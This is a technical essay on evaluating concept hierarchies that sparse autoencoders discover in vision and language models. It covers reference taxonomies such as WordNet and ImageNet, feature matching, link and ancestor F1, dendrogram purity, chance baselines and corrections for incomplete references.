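Fei-Fei Li and colleagues built ImageNet in the late 2000s to train and test object recognition, and took its categories from WordNet. The most common version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images, each labeled with one class. An evaluator can get a hierarchy by following WordNet's hypernym links up from these classes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck et al., 2025) uses this hierarchy to look for SAE features that respond to whole groups of related classes. In the paper's example, the class Pembroke corgi is under corgi, which is under dog.

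The classes are the leaves of this hierarchy, so no image has "corgi" or "dog" as its label. An image counts as a dog if its class lies anywhere under dog, so an inner node contains only images from those of the 1,000 classes that lie under it. For example, ostrich is the only class under ratite, a group of flightless birds that also includes emus. The two concepts have the same images, so no test on those images can show whether a feature stands for ostriches or ratites.

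Dogs cause a different problem, because 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. In WordNet, dog is under domestic animal, and the only other classes there are five kinds of domestic cat. If every class has the same number of images, a feature that fires on every dog and no cat covers 96% of the images under domestic animal, so a matching rule could easily confuse dog with domestic animal. The breeds also carry a lot of weight in any score averaged over links, so it makes sense to report scores for the main branches separately.

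Having only one label per image is also a limitation when an image shows several things. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may be labeled only with the dog's breed, so a sofa feature that correctly fires on it would be counted as firing on a dog.

### Hierarchies of named entities

Language models encode facts about many people, places and companies that are missing from WordNet. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* uses five hierarchies made for studying such entities. The table gives the number of nodes at each level below the root.

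| Domain | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 5 | 22 | 263 | 27,971 | United Nations regions, with place names from an earlier study |
| Research topics | 4 | 25 | 219 | 4,464 | OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research |
| People | 6 | 35 | 224 | – | GPT-5's suggestions, filtered with Wikidata |
| Organisations | 6 | 21 | 235 | – | GPT-5's suggestions, filtered with Wikidata |
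| Organisms | 6 | 87 | 461 | – | An earlier study's list, rearranged by Linnaean taxonomy |

Typical chains run from Cairo to Egypt to Northern Africa to Africa, and from Lionel Messi to soccer player to athlete. Every node has exactly one parent, so someone who was both a film actor and a politician can appear under only one of the two. The links for places mean "is part of". The study treats the other four domains as "is a" hierarchies, but this fits research topics poorly because information retrieval, for example, belongs to the field of information systems but isn't a kind of information system.

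The people and organisations hierarchies call for some caution. The researchers used GPT-5 for these two because Wikidata, a public knowledge base, contains category names that exist for taxonomic convenience and that people seldom use. They then kept only entities found in Wikidata. This confirms that Toyota exists, but not that "automotive company" is the right category for it, and the categories also seem to come from GPT-5. Language models learn from similar text and may share mistakes, so a language model's agreement with these two hierarchies is weaker evidence than its agreement with the other three.

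To attach inputs, the researchers put each name into a prompt and recorded the activation at the name's last token. An evaluator who does the same with SAE features will miss any that fire only on an earlier part of the name.

They also tested the model under study on each link with a multiple-choice question and removed the links it got wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, this left 25,037 of the 27,971 places at the lowest level, but only 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics. The filter is useful because a discovery method shouldn't lose points for a relation that the network never learned. However, each question has only five options, so some unlearned links pass by chance. If the model picked at random whenever it hadn't learned a link, about a third of the surviving research topics would be lucky guesses. The filter also gives each network a different reference, so the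 researchers compared networks using only the links that all four models had answered correctly.

### Word pairs

Some references are just lists of word pairs. BLESS, which Marco Baroni and Alessandro Lenci published in 2011, pairs each of 200 concrete English nouns with its hypernyms, siblings, parts, attributes and typical actions, and with random words. The non-hypernym pairs let an evaluator see what kind of mistake a method makes, such as linking two siblings as parent and child. WordNet is less helpful here, because a link that it lacks may still be correct.

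HyperLex, which Ivan Vulić and colleagues published in 2017, contains 2,616 pairs of nouns or verbs, with people's ratings from 0 to 6 of the degree to which one is a type of the other. It suits methods that give each link a strength, because one can compare the strengths with the ratings directly, without applying a threshold. Unlike WordNet, it can also record that people consider some members of a category more typical than others.

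Researchers have made many other lists from WordNet. Those that Cao, Yamada and colleagues review range from 576 pairs, restricted to words with a single sense, to 230,215 pairs taken from WordNet's definitions. On the smaller list, a probe's accuracy was above 90% when one word of each test pair had appeared in training, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. The probe had apparently learned more about individual words than about the relation. Anyone who trains a probe on a list of pairs should therefore split the list by word, so that no word appears in both the training and the test pairs.

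A list of pairs can't be used to check whether a method combines several links correctly. BLESS and HyperLex also contain words without context, so the evaluator has to supply sentences that use the words in their intended senses.

### Concept banks

A concept bank is a list of concepts that researchers hold back from training and later compare with the discovered ones. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tests a method that finds two levels of concepts below the ones it receives as labels. The paper introduces PseudoKitchens-2 for this test because its other four datasets have no labels for the lowest level. PseudoKitchens-2 contains computer-generated kitchen images, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing.

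Its hierarchy has three groups (fruit, vegetables and pasta), 12 ingredients within them, and 13 variants of apples, potatoes and peppers. Each ingredient or variant has one parent. The labels apply to whole images and cover all three levels (for example, "contains fruit", "contains apples" and "contains green apples"). A program generates the images and chooses their ingredients, so the labels should be nearly complete, which is hard to achieve with photographs. However, the hierarchy has only 25 links, so each missed link lowers recall by four percentage points.

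Hill and colleagues generate each image from one of 12 recipes, so some ingredients co-occur for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. Mince appears only in the chilli recipe, which always includes rice, while rice also appears in risotto. Even if every feature detected its ingredient perfectly, the rice feature would cover every image with mince, and a coverage rule would make rice the parent of mince. This dataset can therefore show when a rule links features because they co-occur rather than because one is more general, provided the evaluator also scores links outside the bank.

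### One concept in three references

In WordNet 3.0, dog has two parents, canine and domestic animal. The path from canine up to animal passes through carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate, whereas domestic animal is directly under animal. Dog is therefore 13 links below the root through canine and 8 through domestic animal.

The ImageNet-1k hierarchy copies WordNet's links, so dog keeps both of its parents, canine and domestic animal. An evaluator who needs a tree has to delete one of them. The hierarchy also has fewer concepts below dog than WordNet does. For example, WordNet lists puppy as a kind of dog, but ImageNet-1k has no puppy class, so a discovered link dog → puppy has nothing to match.

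The entity hierarchy of organisms has shorter chains, such as panther, Carnivora, mammal. Dogs also belong to the order Carnivora, so under the same scheme a dog's only parent is Carnivora, and it can't also be classed as a domestic animal.

A method might return domestic animal → dog, carnivore → dog and mammal → dog, all of which are sensible. In WordNet, only domestic animal → dog is a direct link, though carnivore and mammal are also ancestors of dog. Under the organism scheme, only carnivore → dog is a direct link, mammal is an ancestor, and domestic animal → dog counts as an error. The method gets one direct link out of three under both hierarchies, but a different one in each.

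### Fitting the reference to the network and the data

An SAE can't learn a feature for a concept that never occurs in its training data. Before scoring, the evaluator should count how often each reference concept occurs in the data used to train the features and in the data used to build the graph. If the graph procedure discards features that are active on fewer than 20 inputs, a concept with only ten examples has little chance of appearing. Removing such concepts makes recall fairer, but the evaluator should choose the minimum before seeing the results and report how many concepts were removed. When a removed concept was in the middle of a path, its children should be linked to its parents. For example, if finch and passerine are removed, canary should be placed directly under bird.

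Labels on inner nodes matter most for judging general features. If only the leaves are labeled, the images for bird are just the images of the bird species included as classes. An evaluator can use these to check whether a bird feature fails on roosters, but needs images of other birds to check whether the feature responds to birds in general or only to those species.

The labels should also apply to the same units as the activations. Wittenmayer and colleagues' features respond to image patches, while an ImageNet label describes a whole photograph. If every patch is given the photograph's label, a patch of grass beside a rooster counts as a rooster. One can instead compare the label with each feature's strongest response anywhere in the image, but this brings back false links such as the one between field and cow. Labels for image regions solve the problem, but they take more work to make.

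The network's training data may also have included the reference. WordNet is freely available online, so a large language model has probably trained on parts of it, along with many other taxonomies. This matters for claims that the network worked out the hierarchy from examples, but much less for testing whether a discovery method finds what the network encodes, wherever the network learned it. Image models trained on ImageNet labels are an intermediate case. The ResNet that Olson and colleagues examined had trained only on ImageNet, so it would be unsurprising if its features separated the 1,000 classes. But those labels don't include the hierarchy, so a feature for all whales would still be informative.

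Using the reference in the discovery method is a more serious problem, for instance when developers tune a threshold until the graph matches WordNet. The evaluator should then use a different reference, or a branch that the developers did not use for tuning.

| Reference | Questions it can answer | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet nouns | Does the graph agree with an English taxonomy of common nouns? With part links added, does it also recover parts? | Few names; needs text with labelled senses |
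| ImageNet-1k with WordNet ancestors | Do an image model's features group object classes as WordNet does? | Labels only on leaves; one label per image; many dogs |
| Entity hierarchies | Does a language model encode the categories of named things that it can already classify? | One parent each; some categories probably come from a language model |
| BLESS | Do the links join parents and children, or siblings, parts and unrelated words? | No paths; no sentences |
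| HyperLex | Do stronger links match stronger human judgements? | No paths; no sentences |
| PseudoKitchens-2 | Does a method recover three known levels when the labels are nearly complete? | Only 25 links; one narrow subject |

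## Matching features to concepts and measuring agreement

The features in a discovered graph have numbers instead of names, so an evaluator first decides which feature stands for which concept in the reference hierarchy. The evaluator then checks whether the links between matched features agree with the reference. It helps to report the two steps separately, because a method that finds few recognisable features but links them well can get the same combined score as one that finds many but links them badly.

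### Scoring a feature against a concept

Matching requires inputs with concept labels. One common score is F1. For a given feature and concept, precision is the share of the feature's active inputs that have the concept, recall is the share of the concept's inputs on which the feature is active, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Another common score is ROC-AUC, the probability that the feature is stronger on a random input with the concept than on a random input without it, counting ties as half. A useless feature scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. ROC-AUC doesn't require a cutoff above which the feature counts as active, but it distinguishes poorly between general and specific features.

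Suppose 200 images in a collection of 100,000 show roosters. A bird feature fires on 3,000 images, including 180 of the roosters. A rooster feature fires on 160 of the roosters and on 40 other images. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each feature has the same strength whenever it fires.

| Feature | Precision for "rooster" | Recall | F1 | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooster feature | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
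| Bird feature | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

An evaluator who uses ROC-AUC would match the bird feature to "rooster". The feature's 2,820 false positives barely lower its score, because ROC-AUC counts them as a fraction of the 99,800 images without a rooster. Any parent feature that fires on most examples of a child concept will get a high ROC-AUC for that concept, unless the feature also fires on a large share of the other images.

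The right feature has the highest F1 here, but F1 also depends on how common the concept is. If the collection had only 20 roosters and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the rooster feature's F1 would drop to 0.42. F1 is therefore better for choosing between features for one concept than for comparing concepts.

### One feature per concept, or several

The simplest matching rule assigns each concept its best-scoring feature, but two concepts can get the same feature. Suppose a dataset has 100 dog images, of which 50 show corgis. Feature A fires on all 50 corgis and 20 other dogs. Feature B fires on all 50 other dogs but only 10 corgis, as a dog feature with absorption might.

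| Concept | F1 of feature A | F1 of feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Corgi | 0.83 | 0.18 |

If each concept is matched to its highest-scoring feature, dog and corgi are both matched to feature A. The reference link dog → corgi would then have to run from A to itself, so the method can't get credit for it. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one assignment with the highest total score. Here it matches corgi to A and dog to B, which scores 1.58, compared with 1.00 for the reverse.

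One-to-one matching can lose correct links when an SAE splits a concept. If one feature fires on dogs' faces and another on their bodies, only one of them can be matched to "dog", and a corgi feature linked to the other loses its parent. The evaluator can instead allow several features per concept and merge them into one node that keeps all their links. This tends to favour large dictionaries, because each extra feature is another chance to find the right link. I would make one-to-one matching the main result and report the merged version beside it. A large gap between the two scores suggests that the method has split its concepts, which is a different problem from linking them wrongly.

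The Hungarian algorithm also assigns a feature to every concept it can, even if the best remaining F1 is 0.02, so the evaluator needs to set a minimum score for accepting a match. Features that match nothing then drop out of the comparison. If the discovered path is animal → feature 212 → rooster and feature 212 has no match, deleting it removes the evidence that animal is above rooster. The evaluator should list all ancestor-descendant pairs before removing unmatched features.

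Choosing the best of thousands of features also inflates the score, because some features match a concept by chance. Suppose an SAE has 500 dense features that each fire on a random 30% of images, and a concept has ten labelled examples. A feature that fires on eight of the ten has a ROC-AUC of about 0.75. The chance of firing on at least eight is about 0.16% for one feature, but about 55% for at least one of the 500. On new images, that feature's ROC-AUC would be about 0.5. The evaluator should choose matches on one set of images and report scores on another.

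### The concept-bank procedure

In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) match discovered concepts to a concept bank. They start with a network trained on labels for broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables". For each broad concept, they train SAEs on the network's internal vectors for that concept and treat every feature as a candidate sub-concept. They assign each bank concept, such as "contains onions", to a broad concept in advance. They then match it to the candidate with the highest ROC-AUC under that broad concept, if the score is above 0.7. They leave unmatched candidates out of the evaluation.

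Hill and colleagues use the same procedure for Deep-HiCEM, the deeper version they test on PseudoKitchens-2. Both versions start from labelled parents, such as vegetables, and look for sub-concepts within them, such as onions. The test therefore shows whether the method can find onions among the vegetables, but not whether it would have discovered that onions are vegetables, which makes it easier than a test of fully unsupervised discovery.

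The cutoff of 0.7 is also lenient. When the discovered labels are simply yes or no, as they are here,

ROC-AUC = (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

so a candidate passes if the two rates differ by more than 0.4. One that fires on 90% of the images with onions and 45% of those without would qualify. Neither paper mentions a one-to-one rule, so the same candidate could apparently represent several bank concepts.

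The reported averages cover only matched concepts, so they need a baseline. Hill and colleagues provide one by training a model with the same architecture but no labels for the sub-concepts, then matching its units to the bank. This control reached average ROC-AUCs of 0.73 to 0.88 on five datasets, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the full method. The full method scored higher on every dataset, but a score of 0.85 is much less impressive when the control on the same dataset gets 0.81.

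For Deep-HiCEM on PseudoKitchens-2, the averages were 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants such as green apples. Hill and colleagues matched a majority of the 13 variants in every run, so up to six could be missing from the second average. They also chose the match for each ingredient by averaging its score with those of its variants. This is a sensible way to find the best branch, but it favours candidates whose children already fit the reference. Anyone who then scores links should match each feature separately.

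### Link scores and ancestor scores

Once the features have names, the evaluator can compare two sets of links. Link precision is the share of discovered links that are in the reference, link recall is the share of reference links that the method found, and link F1 combines them with the formula above. Suppose the two hierarchies are:

- Reference: animal → dog, bird; dog → corgi, poodle; bird → rooster, hen
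- Discovered: animal → dog, rooster, hen; dog → corgi, poodle

The discovered graph has no bird node. Three of its five links are in the reference, so precision is 3/5. The reference has six links, so recall is 3/6, and link F1 is 0.55.

Ancestor F1 compares all pairs in which one concept is anywhere above the other. The reference has ten such pairs: six under animal, two under dog and two under bird. The discovered graph has seven, all in the reference. Precision is 7/7, recall is 7/10, and ancestor F1 is 0.82.

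The two numbers differ because they treat the missing bird node differently. Without that node, the method misses three reference links, and link F1 also counts two of its discovered links as wrong, although roosters and hens are animals. Link F1 would still be 0.55 if the method had made the real mistake of placing rooster and hen under dog.

Ancestor F1 does notice that mistake, but it is generous to flat graphs:

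| Graph | Link F1 | Ancestor F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered graph | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| The same, with rooster and hen under dog | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| All six other concepts directly under animal | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The last graph contains no grouping, yet it scores higher than the one that groups the dogs correctly. Perfect ancestor precision in the worked example means only that no discovered ancestor is false, and a single correct link would be enough to achieve it. Ancestor F1 also gives extra weight to deep concepts, since a concept ten levels down appears in at least ten pairs.

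### Lessons from taxonomy extraction

Scoring links this way comes from taxonomy extraction, in which a program arranges a list of terms into a hierarchy. Bordea, Buitelaar and colleagues (2015) ran TExEval (*SemEval-2015 Task 17*), the first shared task on evaluating taxonomy extraction. Six teams submitted 45 taxonomies for chemicals, equipment, food and science. The organisers supplied the terms, so nobody had to match nodes to concepts.

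The organisers also scored two trivial methods. Placing every term directly under the root gave an average link F1 of 0.02. Placing each compound term under any shorter term that it starts or ends with, such as "network science" under "science", gave 0.33. Only one team did better, with 0.39, and its system looked up links in WordNet, which the organisers had used to build half of the references. String matching is a baseline worth running when an evaluator names features automatically and then builds links from the names.

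Bordea and colleagues also used a score for the overall grouping, the cumulative Fowlkes–Mallows measure. It cuts both hierarchies at each level i, which gives two sets of clusters, and compares them by counting pairs of concepts:

Bᵢ = n₁₁ / √((n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁))

Here n₁₁ is the number of pairs that share a cluster in both hierarchies, n₁₀ is the number that share one only in the discovered hierarchy, and n₀₁ is the number that share one only in the reference. The final score averages over levels, giving deeper cuts more weight. The method that puts everything under the root scored 0.42 on one science taxonomy, so a respectable score doesn't guarantee any useful structure.

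The two kinds of score can rank methods in opposite orders. *SemEval-2016 Task 13* (Bordea, Lefever and Buitelaar, 2016) describes the second TExEval, in which string matching had the highest link F1 for environmental terms, at 0.30, but a Fowlkes–Mallows score of 0. A system called QASSIT had a link F1 of only 0.17 but a Fowlkes–Mallows score of 0.43. String matching produced 17 disconnected pieces that covered 123 of the 261 terms, while QASSIT connected all 261. Someone who wants to browse from the root down would probably prefer QASSIT's graph, even though more of its individual links are wrong.

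### Dendrogram purity

Dendrogram purity scores the merge record of a hierarchical clustering, also called a dendrogram, without matching its unnamed inner nodes to concepts. It needs only a class label for each data point at the bottom. For every pair of points with the same label, one finds the smallest branch that contains both and computes the share of points in that branch with that label. *Supervised Hierarchical Clustering with Exponential Linkage* (2019) gives the average over all such pairs as

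DP(T) = (1/|W|) Σ pur(leaves(LCA(i, j)), C(i)), summing over pairs (i, j) in W

W is the set of pairs of points that share a label, C(i) is the set of points with i's label, and LCA(i, j) is the lowest node above both points. The purity pur(S, C) is the share of S that is also in C.

A clustering of three dog pictures and two bird pictures first merges dogs 1 and 2, then merges dog 3 with bird 1, then adds bird 2 to that group, and finally joins the two groups. Dogs 1 and 2 are joined in a branch that contains only dogs, so that pair scores 1. The other two pairs of dogs are joined only at the root, where three of the five pictures are dogs, so each pair scores 0.6. The two birds are joined in a branch that also contains one dog, so that pair scores 0.67. The average over the four pairs is 0.72.

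*Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses Heller and Ghahramani's older sampling version, which picks a random point and then a random partner with the same label. This weights each class by its size, whereas averaging over pairs weights it by roughly the square of its size. In the small example, the sampling version gives 0.71, close to the pair average. The two could differ greatly if ImageNet's dogs were one class and its whales another, so an evaluation should state which version it uses.

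The score's main weakness is that it ignores the hierarchy above the labelled classes. *Objective-Based Hierarchical Clustering of Deep Embedding Vectors* (2020) points out that a tree can arrange the true clusters in an arbitrary hierarchy and still score perfectly. Suppose a tree has pure clusters of ten corgis, ten poodles, ten roosters and ten hens, but joins corgis with roosters and poodles with hens. Its purity is 1 when the labels are the four kinds, but 0.74 when they are "dog" and "bird". A tree that instead joins corgis with poodles and roosters with hens scores 1 with either set of labels. Computing purity with labels from each level of the reference hierarchy therefore captures much of the structure that a single score misses.

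The chance level also rises as classes get larger. If half of the points are dogs, a large random branch is about half dogs, so a score near 0.5 is about what chance would give. If the tree stops at clusters instead of single points, the score for pairs in the same bottom cluster reflects only the flat clustering. *From Logits to Hierarchies* (2024) adds a measure, least hierarchical distance, that uses only same-label pairs in different bottom clusters.

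### Ontological coverage in a vision model

Olson and colleagues measure how neatly the classes that activate a feature fit into one branch of the reference hierarchy, instead of choosing a best match for the feature. They tested this on DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without labels. Their reference hierarchy consisted of the ImageNet-1k classes and their WordNet ancestors. They trained a separate SAE on each of the model's 40 layers, using the vector that summarises the whole image.

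Let C be the set of classes on which a feature is active, and L(h) the set of classes anywhere under concept h. The lowest common hypernym of C is the concept with the fewest classes under it that still includes all of C:

h* = the h that minimises |L(h)|, among concepts with C ⊆ L(h)

The researchers then compute two numbers:

LCH height = (1/|C|) Σ dist(ω, h*), summing over classes ω in C

ontological coverage = |C| / |L(h*)|

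The height is the average number of links from the classes up to h*, so it measures how general the feature is. Ontological coverage, which is unrelated to activation coverage, is the share of h*'s classes on which the feature is active. For example, a feature active on all 118 dog breeds and nothing else has dog as its lowest common hypernym and an ontological coverage of 1.

At layer 24, most features were active either on a single class or on many dissimilar ones. By layer 36, 90 features were active on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. They corresponded to groups such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Across all layers, the counts were:

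| | Number tested | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| DINOv2's original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |

SAE features pass the higher threshold about 80 times as often as random vectors. None of the original units pass it, but there are only an eighth as many of them, so we would expect fewer than one to pass even at the random vectors' rate.

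A feature that is active on a single class automatically has a coverage of 1, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. They don't specify whether the 479 include such features. They present the count as evidence of "superordinate concepts", which suggests that they excluded single-class features, but the definition of coverage allows them. If they did include them, many of the 479 could be single-class features, which are not evidence of hierarchy.

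The 90 features at layer 36 don't have this problem. Even if all the other features among the 479 were single-class, these 90 multi-class features would still outnumber the random vectors that pass, of which there are at most six across all 40 layers. The 114 features with coverage between 0.75 and 0.99 can't be single-class either, although some could be dense. A feature active on 800 of the 1,000 classes gets a coverage of about 0.8 with the root as its hypernym, and one active on every class gets 1. Checking LCH height alongside coverage catches these cases, so the table of counts would be more convincing if it were broken down by height.

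The measure can also give a good feature a very low score. Suppose a feature is active on all 118 dog breeds and on one class of car. The lowest common hypernym would then be a very general concept that includes most of ImageNet, and coverage would drop to about 0.12. F1 with "dog" would still be above 0.99. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes a feature active on seven bird species, also with a coverage of 0.12. The two features get the same score, even though the bird feature is coherent but covers few birds, and the dog feature covers every dog breed and one unrelated class.

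Olson and colleagues don't define when a feature counts as active on a class, and how often stray classes occur depends on the definition. Stray classes will be common if weak activation on a single image is enough, and rare if the feature must be active on most of a class's images.

Finally, ontological coverage scores nodes, not links. A whale feature with perfect coverage shows that the SAE has a feature for a general category, but not that the SAE also has features for killer whales and grey whales, or that a link rule would connect them to the whale feature. The natural next step would be to match these features to their hypernyms, draw links between them and compute link F1.

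### Which baselines an agreement score needs

An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing what a method could score by chance or by using cues much simpler than meaning. Different baselines remove different parts of the method, so one baseline is rarely enough.

Shuffling the links tests whether the agreement depends on which features the method connected. The evaluator keeps the shape of the discovered graph, reassigns the concept names at random, and averages the score over many shuffles. In the worked example, the shuffled graphs average a link F1 of 0.09 and an ancestor F1 of 0.19, compared with 0.55 and 0.82 for the discovered graph.

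A stricter shuffle keeps the general concepts in place and moves only the most specific ones. In the example, animal and dog stay put, while corgi, poodle, rooster and hen change places at random. The averages rise to 0.36 for link F1 and 0.71 for ancestor F1. Most of the 0.82 therefore comes from having the general concepts at the top, and the rest from putting the right animals under dog. With so few nodes, the rest could also be luck, because one random arrangement in six puts both dog breeds under dog.

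The same issue affects studies with human judges. Hill and colleagues asked 20 people whether a discovered sub-concept was an example of its parent. They agreed for 67.9% of the discovered pairs, against 4.0% when a random dictionary word replaced the sub-concept. The 67.9% includes 7.3% who answered that the two were the same thing, which isn't a parent-child relation. Random words are also easy to reject. Replacing the sub-concept with one discovered under a different parent would be a fairer control, because both would come from the same vocabulary and only the link to the parent would be tested.

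To test whether the features themselves matter, the evaluator replaces each feature's direction with a random one and repeats the whole procedure, including the matching, because picking the best of many features can produce a good match by chance. The random features should also fire about as often as the ones they replace. Without a suitable cutoff, a random direction is positive on roughly half of all inputs, so it would do badly just because it fires too often. Olson and colleagues don't report whether they matched their random vectors for frequency, so there is some doubt about how demanding their comparison was.

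Frequency alone can produce agreement. General concepts apply to more inputs than specific ones, and activation coverage tends to choose frequent features as parents, so a link rule can get the levels roughly right without using meaning. To test for this, the evaluator replaces the parent in each link with a random matched feature that fires about as often. For example, a car feature that fires on 3% of images might replace a bird feature that also fires on 3%. If agreement barely drops, the method has mostly recovered how common the concepts are.

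Evaluators should report each baseline's average and its spread over repeated runs. They can then correct the score for chance, as with coverage, using (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline). With the stricter shuffle as the baseline, the worked example's corrected scores are 0.29 for links and 0.40 for ancestors.

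## When the reference is incomplete

Unlike chance agreement, which inflates a method's score, an incomplete reference lowers it. Any valid link the method finds counts as an error if the reference lacks it. How far the score drops depends on whether the reference is missing a concept, a link between two listed concepts, or a label on an input.

### Missing concepts, links and labels

WordNet has no synset for the drink called a mudslide. NLP-progress' *Taxonomy Learning*, a page about benchmarks for extending taxonomies, lists the drink as an example, with cocktail as the correct parent. A feature for this drink would match nothing in WordNet, or would match the landslide by mistake. The page also lists "geoscience", but WordNet lacks only the word, since it already has a synset for earth science, which means the same thing. An evaluator who looks up concepts by name could wrongly conclude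 that the concept is missing.

WordNet can also contain two concepts but omit the link between them. For example, it places *emeritus* under *retiree*. A program tested in *Taxonomy Enrichment with Text and Graph Vector Representations* (2022) placed it under *professor* instead, which counted as an error. That placement is at least defensible, since an emeritus is usually a retired professor.

Such gaps seem to be common. *TaxoLLaMA* (2024) compares three sets of terms and their parents with WordNet. In the largest set, WordNet lacked 354 of the terms and the parents of another 39. It contained both the term and its parent in the remaining 1,092 cases, but had no path between them in 308 (28%) of these. Some of those 308 links may be mistakes in the set itself, so 28% is an upper estimate of how often WordNet was at fault.

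Missing labels affect the matching step. Suppose a sofa feature fires on 500 ImageNet photographs. Of these, 450 show sofas, but only 150 have "sofa" as their single label. The feature's measured precision is therefore 0.30 instead of 0.90. If that is below the cutoff for a match, the comparison also excludes all the feature's links.

Missing labels can also make a feature look better than it is. Wittenmayer and colleagues tested their features on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlines around the parts of objects. Their impurity measure is the entropy of a feature's activation across the outlined parts, with everything outside them labeled "background". A feature that fires on lamps, curtains and trees, none of them outlined, would get a perfect score because all its activation falls in the background. To avoid bias from the annotations, Wittenmayer and colleagues also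 used a consistency score that needs no annotations.

Filling the gaps automatically before the evaluation isn't reliable. *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019), a review of methods for repairing formal concept hierarchies, notes that detection methods usually don't find all the missing information and don't guarantee that what they find is really missing.

### Why an unlisted link is not a wrong link

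A missing link is evidence against that link only if the people who made the reference tried to list every link of that kind. *Toward Completeness in Concept Extraction and Classification* (Hovy, Kozareva and Riloff, 2009) shows how misleading it can be to assume they did. Its program searched the web for phrases such as "people such as Madonna and …", used each new name in further searches, and collected 1,344 names of people. WordNet contained only 23% of them, but human judges accepted 95%. Most of the difference came from 986 correct names missing from WordNet, which has few proper names. For animals, WordNet contained 79% and the judges accepted 71%, so the bias can vary greatly between branches of the same reference.

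An incomplete reference causes the most trouble when evaluating unsupervised methods. A method trained on known parent-child pairs tends to propose links like those in existing taxonomies. An unsupervised method has no such training, and people use it partly to find concepts and relations that nobody has listed. For example, Grandien and colleagues found a link from birds to angels in CLIP. A reference is unlikely to contain that link, even if the link describes CLIP correctly.

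This can reverse a comparison. Suppose methods A and B each propose 100 links:

| Method | Valid links | Share of valid links listed | Valid and listed | Measured precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60% | 48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| B | 70 | 90% | 63 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Method A is more precise, but method B scores higher because the reference contains more of B's valid links. A larger test set from the same reference would make the scores more stable without changing the bias.

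### Correcting precision with a sample

The remedy is adjudication, which means having people or a language model judge the discovered links that the reference does not list. Checking a random sample is usually enough. If a method proposes N links, of which L are listed and U are not, and v of n sampled unlisted links turn out to be valid, then

corrected precision = (L + U × v/n) / N

Method A has 52 unlisted links. Suppose the evaluator adjudicates 26 of them and finds 16 valid. The estimate is 0.48 + 0.52 × 16/26 = 0.80.

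With p = v/n, the standard error of this estimate is

SE = (U/N) × √[ p(1 − p)/(n − 1) × (1 − n/U) ]

The last factor accounts for having checked a large share of the unlisted links. For A, the standard error is 0.036, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.87. That interval applies only to these 100 links. If they are a random sample from a much larger graph, the margin of error grows from 0.07 to roughly 0.1.

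B's score needs the same correction, because comparing A's corrected 0.80 with B's uncorrected 0.63 would exaggerate the difference between them. If the evaluator checks all 37 of B's unlisted links and finds the 7 valid ones, B's score rises to 0.70.

The correction assumes that the sample is random, that the adjudicator makes no mistakes and that every listed link is valid. The last assumption can fail. Linguists translating the taxonomies for the second TExEval, the shared task on taxonomy extraction, noticed that the English original wrongly made "conserve" a kind of "confiture". The evaluator should therefore include some listed links in the sample. It also helps to sample links that involve a missing concept separately from links between two listed concepts, because the share of valid links may differ between the two groups.

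### A reversal in a real evaluation

Bordea and colleagues took such samples in the second TExEval. For each submitted taxonomy, an annotator checked up to 100 random links that were missing from the reference. The table shows the three systems that submitted English taxonomies for one of the food references. The precision figures are calculated from the published F1 scores and link counts, and the last column applies the correction above.

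| System | Links proposed | Measured precision | Valid share of checked unlisted links | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAAR | 4,347 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| TAXI | 1,118 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| JUNLP | 3,015 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

USAAR moves from last place to first. Its taxonomy had 3,716 terms and the reference had 1,556, so at least 2,160 of its terms were missing from the reference. Links to those terms could not count as correct when scored against the reference. With 100 links checked per system, the margins of error are about ±0.08 for USAAR and ±0.06 for TAXI, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

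On a small science taxonomy, the same system proposed 30 links. About 11 were unlisted, and the annotator found none of those valid. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the share of valid unlisted links in one subject will hold in another.

### Recall needs a different correction

Adjudication corrects precision but doesn't by itself correct recall. If USAAR's corrected precision is right, the system found about 3,200 valid food links, roughly twice the 1,587 in the reference. Dividing the first number by the second would give a recall of about 2, but recall can't exceed 1. Newly accepted links have to be added to both the numerator and the denominator, and the denominator should also include the valid links that nobody has found yet.

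Even recall against the listed links alone is hard to interpret. Hovy and colleagues wanted to report recall against WordNet but could not, because they would have had to count the synsets between a root such as animal and its everyday categories, such as dog. Deciding which synsets belong in that range would have taken too much human judgement.

A method can also miss a reference link without being flawed, because one of the link's concepts is absent from the data or the network never learned it. The evaluator can find absent concepts by counting examples. To check whether the network learned the remaining concepts, the evaluator can train a probe for each one and keep only the links whose two concepts the probes can detect on new inputs.

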